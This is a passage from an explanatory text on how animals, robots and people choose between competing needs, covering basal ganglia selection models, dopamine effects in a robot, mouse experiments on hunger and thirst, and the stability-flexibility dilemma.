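The comparison is only partly convincing. In the simulations, a thirstier animal starts drinking sooner, which is a sign of competition by McFarland's test. The jolts are also random, so neither activity determines when the other can run.

If both needs are strong and equal, the two valleys merge into one between them, and the animal dithers. In one simulation, an agent that needed warmth had to fetch food from a cold area. It set out and turned back several times before it was hungry enough to complete the trip. Marshall and colleagues' linear model implies something different, because a gap's growth rate, w − d, doesn't depend on how large the needs are. An experiment that made animals equally hungry and thirsty, first mildly and then severely, might help to decide between the two accounts.

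### Looking for the mechanism in animals

Marshall and colleagues conclude that natural selection should consistently favour cross-inhibition between drives, but this doesn't establish that animals use it. They searched one family of mechanisms, so a different kind might do as well or better. Selection also acts on behaviour, and several mechanisms can produce nearly the same behaviour.

The model assumes that each source meets only one need and that both needs matter equally. Relaxing these assumptions could change the result. Many foods, for example, contain water, which may help explain why deprived animals sometimes eat before they drink. Marshall and colleagues add that if the effects of two needs on survival were linked, it might even be better for the drives to excite each other.

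The model predicts that visits will be irregular in length, whereas positive feedback alone produces regular ones. Some records of feeding and drinking in Barbary doves look similar to the simulated visits, though the experimenters interrupted the birds on a different schedule. This is weak support, because random variation would make visits irregular under any of the models. Visits grow longer over time in one of the published simulations, but the model can also produce visits that get shorter, so the trend in visit length is not much help in testing it either.

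*Need-based prioritization of behavior* describes male mice that could choose between eating and interacting with another mouse. As they got hungrier, they shifted from social contact to feeding. The researchers produced the same shift in well-fed mice by using light to activate neurons that drive hunger. This shows that hunger competes with social motives and that activity in these neurons is enough to shift the choice toward feeding. But the result doesn't distinguish between Ludlow's model, Houston and Sumida's model and the greedy rule, because in all of them a large enough increase in one need changes which activity the animal chooses.

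*Interneuronal Mechanism for Tinbergen's Hierarchical Model of Behavioral Choice* (Pirger, Crossley and colleagues, 2014) traces inhibition between two activities to individual neurons in a pond snail. The researchers gave sugar to 16 hungry snails and then touched them on the lips, as a predator might. The snails pulled back and took about three fewer bites in the 20 seconds after the touch than in the 20 seconds before it, although the sugar was still there.

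Touch activates a neuron called PeD12, which excites both the motor neurons for withdrawal and a second neuron, PlB, which inhibits the feeding network. In recordings from the snails' brains, touch reduced feeding by an average of 2.2 bursts of activity when PeD12 could fire, but only 0.9 when the researchers kept it from firing. Activating PeD12 artificially suppressed feeding about as much as touch did.

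This fits Tinbergen's idea of separate systems with inhibition between them, but the inhibition runs in only one direction. PlB has no effect on PeD12 and no connections to the withdrawal motor neurons. In the equation, c₄ is negative for feeding and zero for withdrawal. The circuit fixes the ranking, so withdrawal always overrides feeding. Pirger and colleagues expected this because earlier work had placed withdrawal at the top of the snail's hierarchy.

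A one-way connection suits a brief escape response, after which the snail can resume its meal. Hunger and thirst have no fixed order of priority, and the argument for mutual inhibition concerns needs like these. Timing is a further difficulty for such needs, because neurons respond within a fraction of a second, but an animal may have to stay with one activity for minutes to make a long walk worthwhile. Bose and colleagues leave open whether a biologically realistic network could switch slowly enough.

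## The basal ganglia as a selection mechanism

The pond snail needs only a one-way connection to rank withdrawal above feeding. A vertebrate has many more activities, and the wiring would grow quickly if each one had to inhibit all the others directly. Ten activities would need 90 connections, since each would inhibit nine others, and an eleventh would add 20 more. If each activity instead had only one line to a central switch and one line back, ten activities would need 20 connections and an eleventh would add two.

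Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, give this saving as one reason to expect a central switch in the vertebrate brain. A separate switch also makes evolution easier, because a change to the way an animal feeds need not upset the way it chooses between feeding and drinking. The proposed switch is the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain. All the main groups of vertebrates appear to have these structures, as we would expect if they solve a problem that every vertebrate faces. Redgrave and colleagues still expect much selection to happen elsewhere in the brain, in circuits with no identifiable switch.

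### What the switch has to do

In this account, all possible actions compete for control of the body. Redgrave and colleagues call an action's strength in this competition its salience. Salience depends on the animal's needs and surroundings, so the salience of eating rises with hunger and with the sight of food.

Other things being equal, the strongest bid should win. The losing bids should then have no effect on the movement, so that a rat running for water doesn't veer towards food on the way. Switching should also be clean, meaning that even a slight lead settles the contest quickly and completely. The last requirement is persistence. In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024) explain that a winner may have to stay in control on a weaker bid than it needed to win. This hysteresis qualifies the first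 requirement, because a persistent animal will sometimes ignore the strongest bid.

### How the circuit releases an action

The output neurons of the basal ganglia are almost always active, and they constantly inhibit the neurons they connect to, including those that produce movement. In primates they fire about 60 times a second, according to Humphries and Gurney's *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*. An action goes ahead when the output neurons inhibiting it go quiet. Ethologists used the same principle, disinhibition, to explain why a stickleback in conflict starts digging.

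Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave turned the proposal into a mathematical model in 2001. Each action has its own channel through the basal ganglia, and its bid enters through both the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus. The striatum inhibits the output neurons of that channel only, while the subthalamic nucleus excites the output neurons of every channel. A bid therefore promotes its own action and hinders all the others.

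A toy version with invented weights shows how this picks a winner. Suppose the output of every channel rests at 10. For each unit of a bid, the striatum subtracts 10 from that bid's own channel, and the subthalamic nucleus adds 5 to all channels. An animal bids 6 for eating and 4 for drinking:

| | Eating | Drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Resting output | 10 | 10 |
| Excitation from the subthalamic nucleus | +50 | +50 |
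| Inhibition from the striatum | −60 | −40 |
| Final output | 0 | 20 |

Prescott and colleagues convert the output y of a channel into a gate e, which multiplies the movement command for that action:

e = 1 − y/c

Here c is the resting output, and e ranges from 0 to 1. In the example, the gate for eating is fully open and the gate for drinking is shut.

The result is less clear when the lead is smaller. At bids of 4.1 and 4, the output for eating is 9.5 and its gate is only 5% open, so the animal would barely move. The loop through the thalamus and cortex solves this. When the basal ganglia release a channel, they also release part of the thalamus, which excites the cortex. The cortex then strengthens the bid it sends back to the striatum.

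Suppose a fully open gate adds 3 to its own bid and a partly open one adds proportionally less. At 5% open, the gate adds 0.15, so the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.25 and the gate opens to 12.5%. After a few more rounds, the loop has increased the lead enough to open the gate fully.

The same loop makes the winner persist. With the extra 3, eating keeps its gate fully open until its original bid drops to 3, even though drinking still bids 4. Just below 3, the gate starts to close. This weakens the feedback, which closes the gate further, and drinking takes over. Eating needed a bid above 4 to win but only 3 to stay in control. This margin of 1 corresponds to B in the earlier worked example, and increasing the feedback from 3 to 5 would raise the margin to 3.

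A third bid can stop the animal from acting. If the animal in the table also bids 4 for grooming, the subthalamic nucleus adds 70 to every channel instead of 50. The output for eating rises to 20, and the animal does nothing even though eating has a clear lead. In the model, another structure, the external globus pallidus, prevents this. The subthalamic nucleus excites it, and it inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, so more bids lead to stronger inhibition. If this inhibition brought the excitation back to 50, eating would be selected again.

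Redgrave and colleagues cite experiments on rats that are consistent with this account. When researchers used drugs to remove the inhibition from a midbrain area that controls orienting, the rats seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and, if possible, biting it. Their head and mouth movements were still well coordinated, so other circuits must have been organising the bite. The basal ganglia seem to normally suppress these responses.

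### A robot that eats and digests

Girard, Cuzin and colleagues (2003), in *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, used the model to control a Lego robot that had to survive. The floor had sixteen grey tiles, two dark tiles for "ingesting" and two bright tiles for "digesting". On a dark tile the robot gained potential energy, which it could use only after converting it on a bright tile. If it never converted any, it would run out of energy in less than nine minutes. They counted a controller as successful if it kept the robot going for at least an hour.

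They compared the model with a winner-takes-all controller, which always performed the action with the strongest bid and had no feedback to favour the current action. Both controllers kept the robot alive for over an hour in every run. In the first experiment, the robot could wander, avoid obstacles, ingest and digest. Another experiment added resting, which used energy at half the usual rate.

| Median over runs | Basal ganglia model | Winner-takes-all |
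|---|---|---|
| *Without resting* | | |
| Length of an ingesting bout (time steps) | 253 | 141 |
| Length of a digesting bout (time steps) | 212 | 139 |
| Store of potential energy (maximum 1) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| *With resting* | | |
| Length of a resting bout (time steps) | 1,728 | 485 |
| Potential energy gained per second | 0.0018 | 0.0022 |
| Store of potential energy (maximum 1) | 0.94 | 0.81 |

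When the robots could not rest, persistence changed behaviour but saved no energy, because every action used the same amount of energy. The winner-takes-all robot made up for its short visits by ingesting more often, about 41 times an hour against 29, and the two robots' energy stores were not significantly different. When resting was available, the persistent robot drew about 18% less energy from its surroundings and still kept a fuller store. It rested no more often than the other robot, but more than three times as long. The median numbers of bouts for all five activities add up to about 420 an hour for the persistent robot and about 870 for the winner-takes-all robot.

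Girard and colleagues also tested dithering directly by adding grooming, which had no effect on the robot's energy. A dirty robot that was low on potential energy stood on a dark tile, so grooming and ingesting were both high priorities. The winner-takes-all robot kept switching between the two. With the basal ganglia model, adjusting the feedback could lengthen each bout of grooming or ingesting. The paper gives an example of each robot but no statistics, so its evidence on dithering is weaker than its evidence on energy.

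Persistence also had an unexpected benefit. The winner-takes-all robot often overshot the centre of a tile before stopping, because communication with its computer was slow. The persistent robot usually stopped closer to the centre, because the feedback had begun to build up the bid when the robot reached the edge of the tile.

The feedback could also be dangerous. If a robot started ingesting in the wrong place, it would gain nothing, but the feedback would keep other actions from taking over, and the robot could "die" there. Girard and colleagues prevented this by multiplying the darkness of the floor by the robot's lack of potential energy, so that the bid to ingest was strong only when both were high.

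The experiment shows that persistence can help a robot, but not that the robot needs a model of the basal ganglia to persist. It did not include a winner-takes-all controller with a fixed bonus for the current action, which would have tested this. Girard and colleagues accept that a simple feedback loop could add persistence to winner-takes-all selection, but they argue that it would then need something like the model's control circuit to keep the feedback from growing uncontrollably. They also tuned the two controllers separately by hand, so the bids for wandering and for avoiding obstacles had different weights in the two robots. This may account for part of the difference in how often they switched actions.

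### Too little dopamine and too much

Dopamine is a chemical signal that adjusts how strongly the striatum responds to its inputs. Redgrave and colleagues concluded from earlier drug studies that moderate increases in dopamine tend to make animals switch behavior more readily, while reductions tend to make them switch less. The 2024 study by Prescott and colleagues tested a range of simulated dopamine levels in a robot and found a more complicated relationship.

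Two main populations of neurons carry signals out of the striatum. Those in the direct pathway inhibit the output neurons of the basal ganglia, which releases an action. Those in the indirect pathway act through the globus pallidus and subthalamic nucleus to excite the same output neurons. Dopamine strengthens the response of the first population and weakens that of the second. Prescott and colleagues represent the background dopamine level by a number λ. They multiply the inputs to the direct pathway by 1 + λ and those to the indirect pathway by 1 − λ, so raising λ makes every action easier to release.

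They first ran the circuit without a robot, holding one bid constant and slowly increasing the other until it took over. In the most persistent cases, the increasing bid had to reach 1.76 times the constant one, a much larger margin than the illustrative multiple of 1.2 for Ludlow's model. But when both bids were strong and nearly equal, the circuit did not produce a clean winner at any level of dopamine. It therefore fails the requirement for clean switching in cases such as an animal that is both very hungry and very thirsty.

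The robot's task was based on the behaviour of a hungry rat in an unfamiliar arena. At first, simulated fear kept the robot near the walls. As fear fell and hunger rose, it had to find a small cylinder, pick it up and carry it to a lit corner. Prescott and colleagues tested 18 levels of dopamine. They ran five two-minute trials at each level, and some extra trials at levels where the results were mixed.

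At levels from 0.20 to 0.28 the robot succeeded in all 30 trials. At 0.12 and below it moved slowly, because its gates opened only partway. At 0.03 it stayed still for an average of 38 seconds per trial, although it had reason to move. In the preprint of the same study, Prescott and colleagues describe a run at 0.06 in which the robot crept towards a wall and stopped a few centimetres short. Its fear had fallen and its hunger had risen until the two bids were nearly equal, and neither could open its gate. It moved again only when it became hungrier.

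Low dopamine also made the robot stop actions too soon. In 80% of trials at a dopamine level of 0.12, it grasped a cylinder but abandoned the movement before raising its arm. Its sensors then registered the lowered arm as a wall, and the robot turned away from it. Because the arm turned too, the robot kept circling until the trial ended.

Too much dopamine caused a different problem. Above about 0.3, losing actions began to interfere with the winning action's movement. In one trial, the robot had to back away from a cylinder to make room for its arm, but the command to approach cylinders was still partly active and drove it forwards. It missed the cylinder, searched until it found it again, and missed again. Because it kept failing, it stayed hungry, which kept the bids for both actions high. At 0.40 and 0.43 more than half the trials failed, and at 0.46 all of them did.

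The leaks also made the robot dither. A complete round of avoiding and foraging takes at least seven bouts of activity, but at 0.40 and 0.43 the successful robots averaged 21. When Prescott and colleagues allowed only the winning action to control the motors, the average dropped to 9. Without this filter, a partly active search for cylinders pushed the robot off course while it was following a wall. It lost contact with the wall, the bid for wall-following collapsed, and the robot switched to another action. So a controller can dither even when its feedback favours the current action, if interference from the losing actions disrupts the conditions that the current action depends on.

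Persistence was therefore greatest at intermediate dopamine levels. The effect also depended on how strong the bids were. With low dopamine, the robot tended to fail when it found a cylinder early, before hunger had strengthened its bid. With high dopamine, it tended to fail when it found one late, because stronger bids leaked more. Prescott and colleagues suggest that this dependence may help explain why animal studies of dopamine and the timing of behaviour disagree. Most levels were tested in five trials, so the exact boundaries are uncertain. For example, the robot succeeded in every trial at 0.37 but not at 0.34.

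The robot's behavior has parallels in Parkinson's disease, which destroys neurons that supply dopamine to the striatum and causes slow movement and difficulty starting to move. Some patients who freeze can walk more easily over stripes painted on the floor, perhaps because the stripes strengthen the bid for stepping. These similarities are suggestive, but the robot's designers set the weights of its bids by hand and held its simulated dopamine constant during each trial. In animals, dopamine changes with stress, motivation and reward.

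### The common currency

The switch can compare hunger with fear only if both are measured on the same scale. Redgrave and colleagues call this scale a common currency and list it among the conditions for central selection. Critics can object that this assumes much of the problem is already solved, because if something outside the basal ganglia has worked out how much a given hunger matters relative to a given danger, the switch only has to pick the larger value.

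In both robots, the designers chose how to weight the bids. Girard and colleagues gave wandering a bid that included 0.9 times the robot's lack of energy and 0.8 times its lack of potential energy. The circuit has no way to check whether such weights are right. If the post robot's designer gave letters too much weight, the circuit would keep selecting delivery, without distortion or dithering, until the battery was empty.

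Redgrave and colleagues offer a possible neural basis for the common currency, the shared scale on which competing needs are compared. In a 1996 model of the cortex, the pattern of activity in a population of neurons represents what a signal is about, while the total activity represents how important it is. The basal ganglia could then compare totals without interpreting the patterns. In support, they cite recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys, in which the strength of the population's signal influenced when the animal moved, but not where. This shows how the brain could signal the importance of a need, but not how it weighs different needs against each other.

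Evolution and learning could set that rate. Humphries and Gurney point to later work in which dopamine signals errors in predicting reward, and these errors adjust the connections from the cortex to the striatum. An animal that repeatedly gets more reward from an action than it expected would come to bid more for it. This is a plausible explanation for choices an animal makes often, but it works less well for rare dangers. An animal may not survive them to learn from them, so the rate would have to depend more on inherited weights.

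Banks and Sundaram proved that when switching carries a penalty, scoring each option separately and picking the highest score is not always optimal. This limit also applies to bids in the basal ganglia model, where feedback is roughly a bonus for the current action. The model can therefore select the highest bid cleanly and still make the wrong choice. This isn't a strong objection to a theory of the brain, since a mechanism can evolve by natural selection if it works well enough.

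Prescott and colleagues reply that the brain may also have ways of choosing that don't compare salience, and that these could work alongside the basal ganglia. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because when an animal doesn't choose the most salient action, its basal ganglia could have failed or another mechanism could have made the choice.

### Choosing an action or setting its vigour

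In 2013 Cui and colleagues recorded from the direct and indirect pathways in mice and found that both became more active when the animals started a movement. This conflicts with a popular simplification of the circuit, which treats the direct pathway as an accelerator and the indirect pathway as a brake. If that were accurate, activity at the start of a movement should rise in the direct pathway and fall in the indirect one.

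This is a problem for the accelerator-and-brake account, but less so for the model of Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave. In their circuit every bid goes to both populations in the striatum, so a strong bid should excite both. The direct pathway releases the winner, while the indirect pathway helps to adjust the general level of inhibition. The model does require that inhibition of the output neurons outweighs excitation within the winning channel. A recording that sums the activity of many neurons can't test this, because it doesn't separate the winning channel from its rivals.

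A more basic challenge is the view that other parts of the brain choose the action and the basal ganglia only set its vigour, meaning how fast and how forcefully the animal carries it out. Some of the drug evidence fits this view. Prescott and colleagues note that, at certain doses, drugs that block dopamine make animals respond more slowly and give up sooner without changing which goal they pursue. If the drugs impaired selection, we might expect the animals to pursue the wrong goal as well.

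But the selection model also predicts slow movement. Its gate multiplies the movement command, so an action with a half-open gate runs at reduced strength. Low dopamine slowed the robot in this way, although the circuit was designed to select actions. We therefore can't use slowness to decide between the two views, and one mechanism could both select actions and set their strength.

Prescott and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used light to activate basal ganglia output neurons in rats. These neurons normally fire in rhythm with licking, and activating them suppressed licking without affecting other behaviours, such as blinking and whisking. This selective effect is harder to explain if the basal ganglia only control vigour in general. Even so, the choice to lick could have come from the cortex, with the basal ganglia only passing it on or holding it back.

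A sharper test would weaken the bid for food inside the striatum while an animal chose between food and water at equal distances. If the basal ganglia select the action, the animal should go to the water. If they only set vigour, it should still go to the food, but more slowly.

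## How a brain holds one goal and lets it go

An animal midway between food and water is also the subject of an old philosophical puzzle. Aristotle described a man exactly as hungry as he is thirsty who stands between food and drink and starves because nothing moves him either way, a conclusion Aristotle considered absurd. Later writers turned the man into a donkey and named it after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher. Buridan never discussed the donkey, but he held that the will can't choose between two equally good courses and has to wait until something changes.

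In the puzzle, hunger and thirst pull directly on behaviour, so equal needs cancel out. Reverdy and Koditschek's robot can get stuck this way between two places it has to visit. To find out what animals do, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty, like the donkey, a choice between food and water.

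### Hungry and thirsty mice

The experiment covered 22 sessions with 15 mice that were short of both food and water. Each mouse had its head held still in front of two spouts equally far from its mouth, one for water and one for salted liquid food. The salt kept the food from relieving thirst. On two-thirds of trials, an odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which it got. On the other trials, a different odour signalled that neither was available. Each reward was a droplet of about 5 microlitres, so a mouse needed hundreds of trials to satisfy both needs.

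Changing spouts took only a movement of the tongue. When switching takes this little effort, the best policy in the earlier model of food and water is to attend to the larger need until the two are equal and then alternate quickly.

Richman and colleagues compared the mice with three possible strategies. A mouse that satisfied one need completely before turning to the other would switch only once. A mouse that always served the larger need would alternate at regular intervals, because food and water take time to reduce hunger and thirst. A mouse that chose at random each time would produce short, irregular runs of the same choice.

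None of these matched what the mice did. They stayed with one spout for a long bout, then suddenly switched to the other. When their needs were roughly balanced, they repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time. Bout lengths fitted a process with about a 6% chance of switching at every choice, however long the bout had lasted. Bouts then average about 16 choices, but some end almost at once and others last much longer.

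The greater a mouse's thirst relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water. But its previous choice predicted the next one better than its needs did, and the mouse generally repeated that choice more than 80% of the time, even when the other need was greater.

Richman and colleagues measured need indirectly. They defined a mouse's thirst at any moment by how much more water it drank before the end of the session, and hunger in the same way. If this measure poorly reflects how thirsty a mouse is at the time, it would make need look less important than it is.

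Restraint doesn't seem to have caused the bouts. In another version, mice moved freely in a chamber where the lever for each reward was diagonally opposite the port that delivered it. They repeatedly had to run through the centre, midway between food and water, but they still chose in long bouts with sudden switches.

### A goal that precedes the choice

In seven of the mice, the researchers recorded from many hundreds of neurons at once, using four probes that passed through the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, hypothalamus and midbrain. They focused on the second before each odour, when the mouse didn't yet know whether it would have a choice.

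About 20% of the neurons already carried information about which spout the mouse would pick if it got the chance. These neurons were spread over many regions, and their combined activity predicted the choice with high accuracy. The prediction was equally accurate after unrewarded trials, so the activity wasn't just an after-effect of the last drop of food or water. Small movements of the mouse's face and body also predicted the choice, but less accurately.

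The prediction failed just before a switch, when the activity tended to lie between its usual patterns for food and for water. The researchers could use this in-between activity to predict the switch.

The mice therefore had something like a current goal that lasted from one trial to the next. This answers the puzzle, because a donkey with such a goal has already settled on food or water before anyone offers it a choice. It also adds to the basal ganglia account, in which a central switch compares bids, because a lasting goal could raise one bid before the comparison begins.

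Richman and colleagues found no region that controlled the switches, although they recorded from only a small fraction of the brain and may have missed one.

### A landscape with noise

To explain the bouts, Richman and colleagues treat the goal as a point drifting over a landscape. The landscape has a well for food, a well for water and a third for all other needs. Hunger deepens the food well and thirst deepens the water well. When the odour arrives, the mouse chooses according to which well's zone the point is in. The height of the landscape at position x is

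U(x) = −log[ sTΦ_w(x) + sHΦ_f(x) + Φ_o(x) ]

T is thirst and H is hunger. Each Φ is a bell-shaped curve centred on one of the wells (water, food and other), and s sets the weight of hunger and thirst relative to other needs. The minus sign turns the peaks of the curves into wells. In each short time step dt, the point moves according to

x(t + dt) = x(t) − g∇U dt + n√dt N

The slope of the landscape, ∇U, pulls the point downhill with strength g. N is a random push in any direction, and n sets its strength. If the point starts on the ridge exactly between two equal wells, the slope there is zero, but the first random push moves it off the ridge, and the slope then pulls it into one of the wells.

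The balance between g and n determines how persistent the animal is. Richman and colleagues fitted both to the behaviour of the mice, then simulated two more extreme settings:

| | g | n | g/n² | Simulated behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much noise | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0.03 | Switches very often |
| Fitted to the mice | 2.44 | 2.74 | 0.32 | Long bouts, sudden switches |
| Too much slope | 8.0 | 0.5 | 32 | Gets stuck in one well |

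Too much noise makes the animal dither, and too much slope makes it persist long after it should have changed. The researchers speculate that the first may resemble the disorganised behaviour of some people with schizophrenia, and the second the restricted behaviour of some autistic people, but they did not test this.

The model also implies that a mouse is more likely to change its goal the longer it waits. When the needs are balanced, the probability that the point has moved to the other well after t seconds is approximately

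½(1 − e^(−2ωt))

where ω is the rate at which it crosses the ridge. The fitted values make ω about 0.009 per second. The probability of a switch is then 8% after 10 seconds, roughly the time between trials, and 33% after a minute. However long the wait, it never exceeds 50%, because by then the point is equally likely to be in either well.

The mice did switch more often after longer waits, though the match was only moderate (R² = 0.41). This isn't an independent test, since the researchers had used the waiting times to fit the model.

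Strong, equal needs make an animal dither in the landscape of Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues, but not in Marshall and colleagues' linear model. In the equation for U, doubling both needs lowers the two wells and the ridge between them by almost the same amount, so the animal should switch about as often as before. The mouse sessions could test this, because the mice's needs were strong at the start and weaker later, but sometimes just as balanced.

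Something outside the landscape could also cause the switches. Richman and colleagues simulated this alternative by reducing the noise until the point never left its well by itself, then adding occasional pushes strong enough to move it. The recordings fitted the noise-driven model better. However, the simulated pushes were all equally strong, and the researchers acknowledge that the two models are harder to tell apart when the pushes vary. The result is therefore stronger evidence against uniform external pushes than against external influence in general.

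### Making mice thirsty with light

McFarland's test for competition between drives requires making an animal thirstier. Richman and colleagues could do this within seconds by using light to activate neurons that normally respond when the body is short of water. They stimulated these neurons for 10 seconds at a time in two mice that were hungry but not thirsty and two that were neither.

The hungry mice sometimes switched from food to water and sometimes kept eating, although the stimulation was the same each time. Mice that had stopped responding to the odour sometimes began to drink. In both groups, choices of water continued for at least 10 seconds after the light went off.

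In the model, stimulation briefly deepens the water well. This makes the point more likely to move there, but it may not cross the ridge before the extra depth is gone. If it does cross, it can stay in the water zone afterwards. In recordings from two mice with no spouts in front of them, stimulation likewise moved brain activity towards the pattern for water on average, but sometimes had no obvious effect.

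This is the best evidence that need acts on the goal rather than directly on the choice, though it comes from very few animals. To match the results closely, the researchers also had to multiply g by 3.3, a value they chose for the best fit. They report a similar but less exact pattern without this change.

### Need and motivation

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, suggest a different reason why a goal might outlast the need that started it. They define need as the deficit an animal expects to have, so need falls as soon as food is within reach. If a mouse with a deficit of 10 finds food worth 6, its need drops to 4 before it takes a bite.

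An animal driven by need alone could therefore lose interest just as it reached its food. Kim and colleagues propose that need instead builds up into motivation, M, over time:

M(t) = ∫ (aN − leak) dt

N is the need, a is a scaling factor, and the integral starts when the animal gains access to food. The animal eats while M is above a threshold.

Researchers looked for the model's two quantities, need and motivation, in two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus of hungry mice. In AgRP neurons, activity fell when a mouse set out for food and when it touched the food, as the model predicts for need. In neurons of the lateral hypothalamus that have receptors for the hormone leptin, activity rose at both moments, as the model predicts for motivation.

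These results alone could mean that the leptin-receptor neurons carry an inverted version of the AgRP neurons' signal. The researchers therefore recorded a longer sequence in which the mice reached food, ate and then lost access to it. Need should rise again when access ends, while motivation should stay low, having fallen after the meal. The leptin-receptor neurons' activity fitted motivation better than inverted need.

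Kim and colleagues also activated each group of neurons with light for 10 seconds in well-fed mice. The mice kept eating after stimulation of the AgRP neurons ended, but stopped at once when stimulation of the leptin-receptor neurons ended. Their equation explains the difference. If AgRP stimulation adds 3 units of motivation per second, the leak removes 1, and the threshold is 5, the mouse starts eating after 2.5 seconds and its motivation is 20 when the light goes off. The mouse then keeps eating for the 15 seconds its motivation takes to drain to the threshold. Stimulating the leptin-receptor neurons raises motivation directly, so the increase ends when the light goes off.

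The researchers suggest that accumulated motivation could also explain why the mice choosing between food and water persisted. It would account for the drinking that continued after artificial thirst had ended. But a steady leak would make each bout end at a predictable time, whereas those mice were equally likely to switch at any point in a bout. Accumulation would probably need noise as well to explain this. Kim and colleagues tested their model only on feeding, so how it would handle two competing needs is unknown.

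### The stability-flexibility dilemma

People face a related problem when they must concentrate on one task but stay ready for another. Psychologists call this the stability-flexibility dilemma. Holding a task more firmly protects it from distraction but makes it slower to change. *Stability and flexibility in cognitive control* describes this in terms of a landscape too, where a deeper basin makes a goal harder to disturb and harder to leave.

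In *Constraints associated with cognitive control and the stability-flexibility dilemma*, Musslick, Jang and colleagues (2018) cite work by Goschke from 2000 in which people who applied more control to one task had more difficulty switching to another. They built a model to investigate why people don't concentrate as hard as they can.

In their model, two units represent two tasks, such as naming the colour of an object and naming its shape. Each unit excites itself and inhibits the other, and an instruction adds 1 to the input of the task to be done now. The activity of unit i is

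act_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−g·net_i))

Here net_i is the unit's total input, and g is the gain, which controls how sharply activity responds to input. (It isn't the g of the mouse model, though it has a similar effect.) The next table works out what happens at two levels of gain, leaving out the model's smoothing over time:

| | Gain 1 | Gain 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of the current task | 0.80 | 1.00 |
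| Activity of the other task | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Input to the old task just after the instruction changes | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Input to the new task just after the instruction changes | 0.60 | 0.06 |

At a gain of 3, the current task has almost complete control, so the object's irrelevant feature hardly interferes. But when the instruction changes, the old task still gets far more input than the new one, because it excites itself and suppresses the new one. At a gain of 1, the irrelevant feature interferes more, but the new task becomes stronger than the old one straight away.

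Musslick and colleagues simulated gains from 0.1 to 3. Higher gain made the model faster and more accurate overall and reduced interference from the irrelevant feature, but switching tasks impaired its performance more. The gain that gave the highest accuracy fell steadily as they raised the probability of a switch from 10% to 90%. In this model, limited concentration is a sensible adaptation to changing tasks.

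In *Stability-Flexibility Dilemma in Cognitive Control*, Musslick and Bizyaeva (2019) tested whether people adapt in the same way. They varied how often participants had to switch tasks and estimated each person's gain from their responses. People who had to switch more often behaved as if their gain were lower, although their gain differed from the values that would have been best for them. The analysis included only people who were more than 65% accurate, so it may have left out some people who found switching hardest.

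The dilemma may not be as strict as the model implies. Geddert (2024), in *Behavioral and Computational Mechanisms of Independent Cognitive Stability and Flexibility Adaptation*, notes that stability and flexibility are often inversely related, but this doesn't mean one mechanism has to control both. Bartossek found the inverse relationship in two experiments but not in an earlier study. *The Dynamics of Stability and Flexibility* (2025) modelled people who had to remember an extra task while doing another, and its results are consistent with stability and flexibility being two abilities that can vary independently.

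Rewards can also change how much people's performance drops when they switch tasks. In *How Sequentially Changing Reward Prospect Modulates Meta-control*, people performed equally well overall when the reward on offer had just increased and when it had stayed high. Switching lowered their performance by a relatively large amount when the reward had stayed high, but by a negligible amount when it had just increased. People therefore seem able to loosen their hold on a task without performing worse overall, at least for a short time. The experiments didn't measure resistance to distraction, so people may have become more distractible without the results showing it.

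The human and mouse experiments study different kinds of flexibility. In a switching task, a person gets a signal to change, and researchers measure how quickly they respond. A mouse between two spouts gets no such signal, and the landscape model attributes its switches to noise. The depth of the well could affect both kinds of flexibility, but an agent might respond promptly to signals and still rarely switch without one.

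### Beyond two needs and two spouts

Priority stability means that a goal should change only for good reason. Many of the mice's switches had no particular reason, since their needs had barely changed. Switching did them little harm, because each drop was useful on its own and the other spout was always available. But a post robot that abandoned letters at random halfway to the office would lose all the work it had done.

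The experiments can't show whether mice adjust their persistence to such losses, as Larkin and McFarland's doves did, because Richman and colleagues never varied the distance. Even the mice that ran freely travelled about as far to repeat a choice as to change it. The landscape model could produce longer visits if g rose or n fell with distance, but the researchers don't yet know what sets either value in the brain.

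Hunger and thirst are also unusually similar. Both grow slowly, both can wait a few minutes, and the mice could satisfy both in the same way. A mouse facing a predator can't wait for a random push to change its goal. The model combines everything except hunger and thirst into one well of constant strength, which suits a mouse in a quiet laboratory but leaves out needs that appear suddenly.

More than three needs would complicate the landscape. Richman and colleagues placed their three wells at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but a two-dimensional landscape has no room for a fourth well as far from each of them as they are from one another. Either the landscape would need a third dimension or some goals would have to be closer together than others. If the spacing were uneven, an animal's next goal would depend partly on which one it was leaving.

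## When an urgent demand should interrupt

A hungry mouse can wait a few minutes for a drink, but it must run from a cat immediately. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) asked what this difference in urgency requires of an agent that works on one goal at a time. He described people as working through a hierarchy of goals. For example, to reach a distant address you walk to the end of the block, and to do that you take a step. A goal at any level ends when the person achieves it, gets a good enough result, or runs out of time or methods to try.

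The simplest way to handle a new goal is to make it wait until the current one ends. According to Simon, such a queue works if the goals together take up only a small part of the agent's time and each arises long enough before its deadline. Suppose the post robot's longest delivery takes 15 minutes and the trip to the charger takes 5. A battery warning that comes 20 minutes before the charge runs out can wait in the queue, but the robot can't finish a delivery before avoiding a person who steps out of a doorway.

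For such cases Simon proposed an interrupt system, a process that watches almost continuously for urgent conditions, either running alongside the main activity or alternating with it in frequent short turns. The process must also be able to set the current activity aside, which the agent may later resume or abandon. In people, Simon thought, interruptions come from sudden events such as loud noises, from bodily needs, and from memories that bring on anxiety. A bodily need interrupts once it passes a threshold. Hunger, for example, has to begin early enough that the food stored in the body will last through the likely length of the search. The post robot's threshold of 30 was set in the same way.

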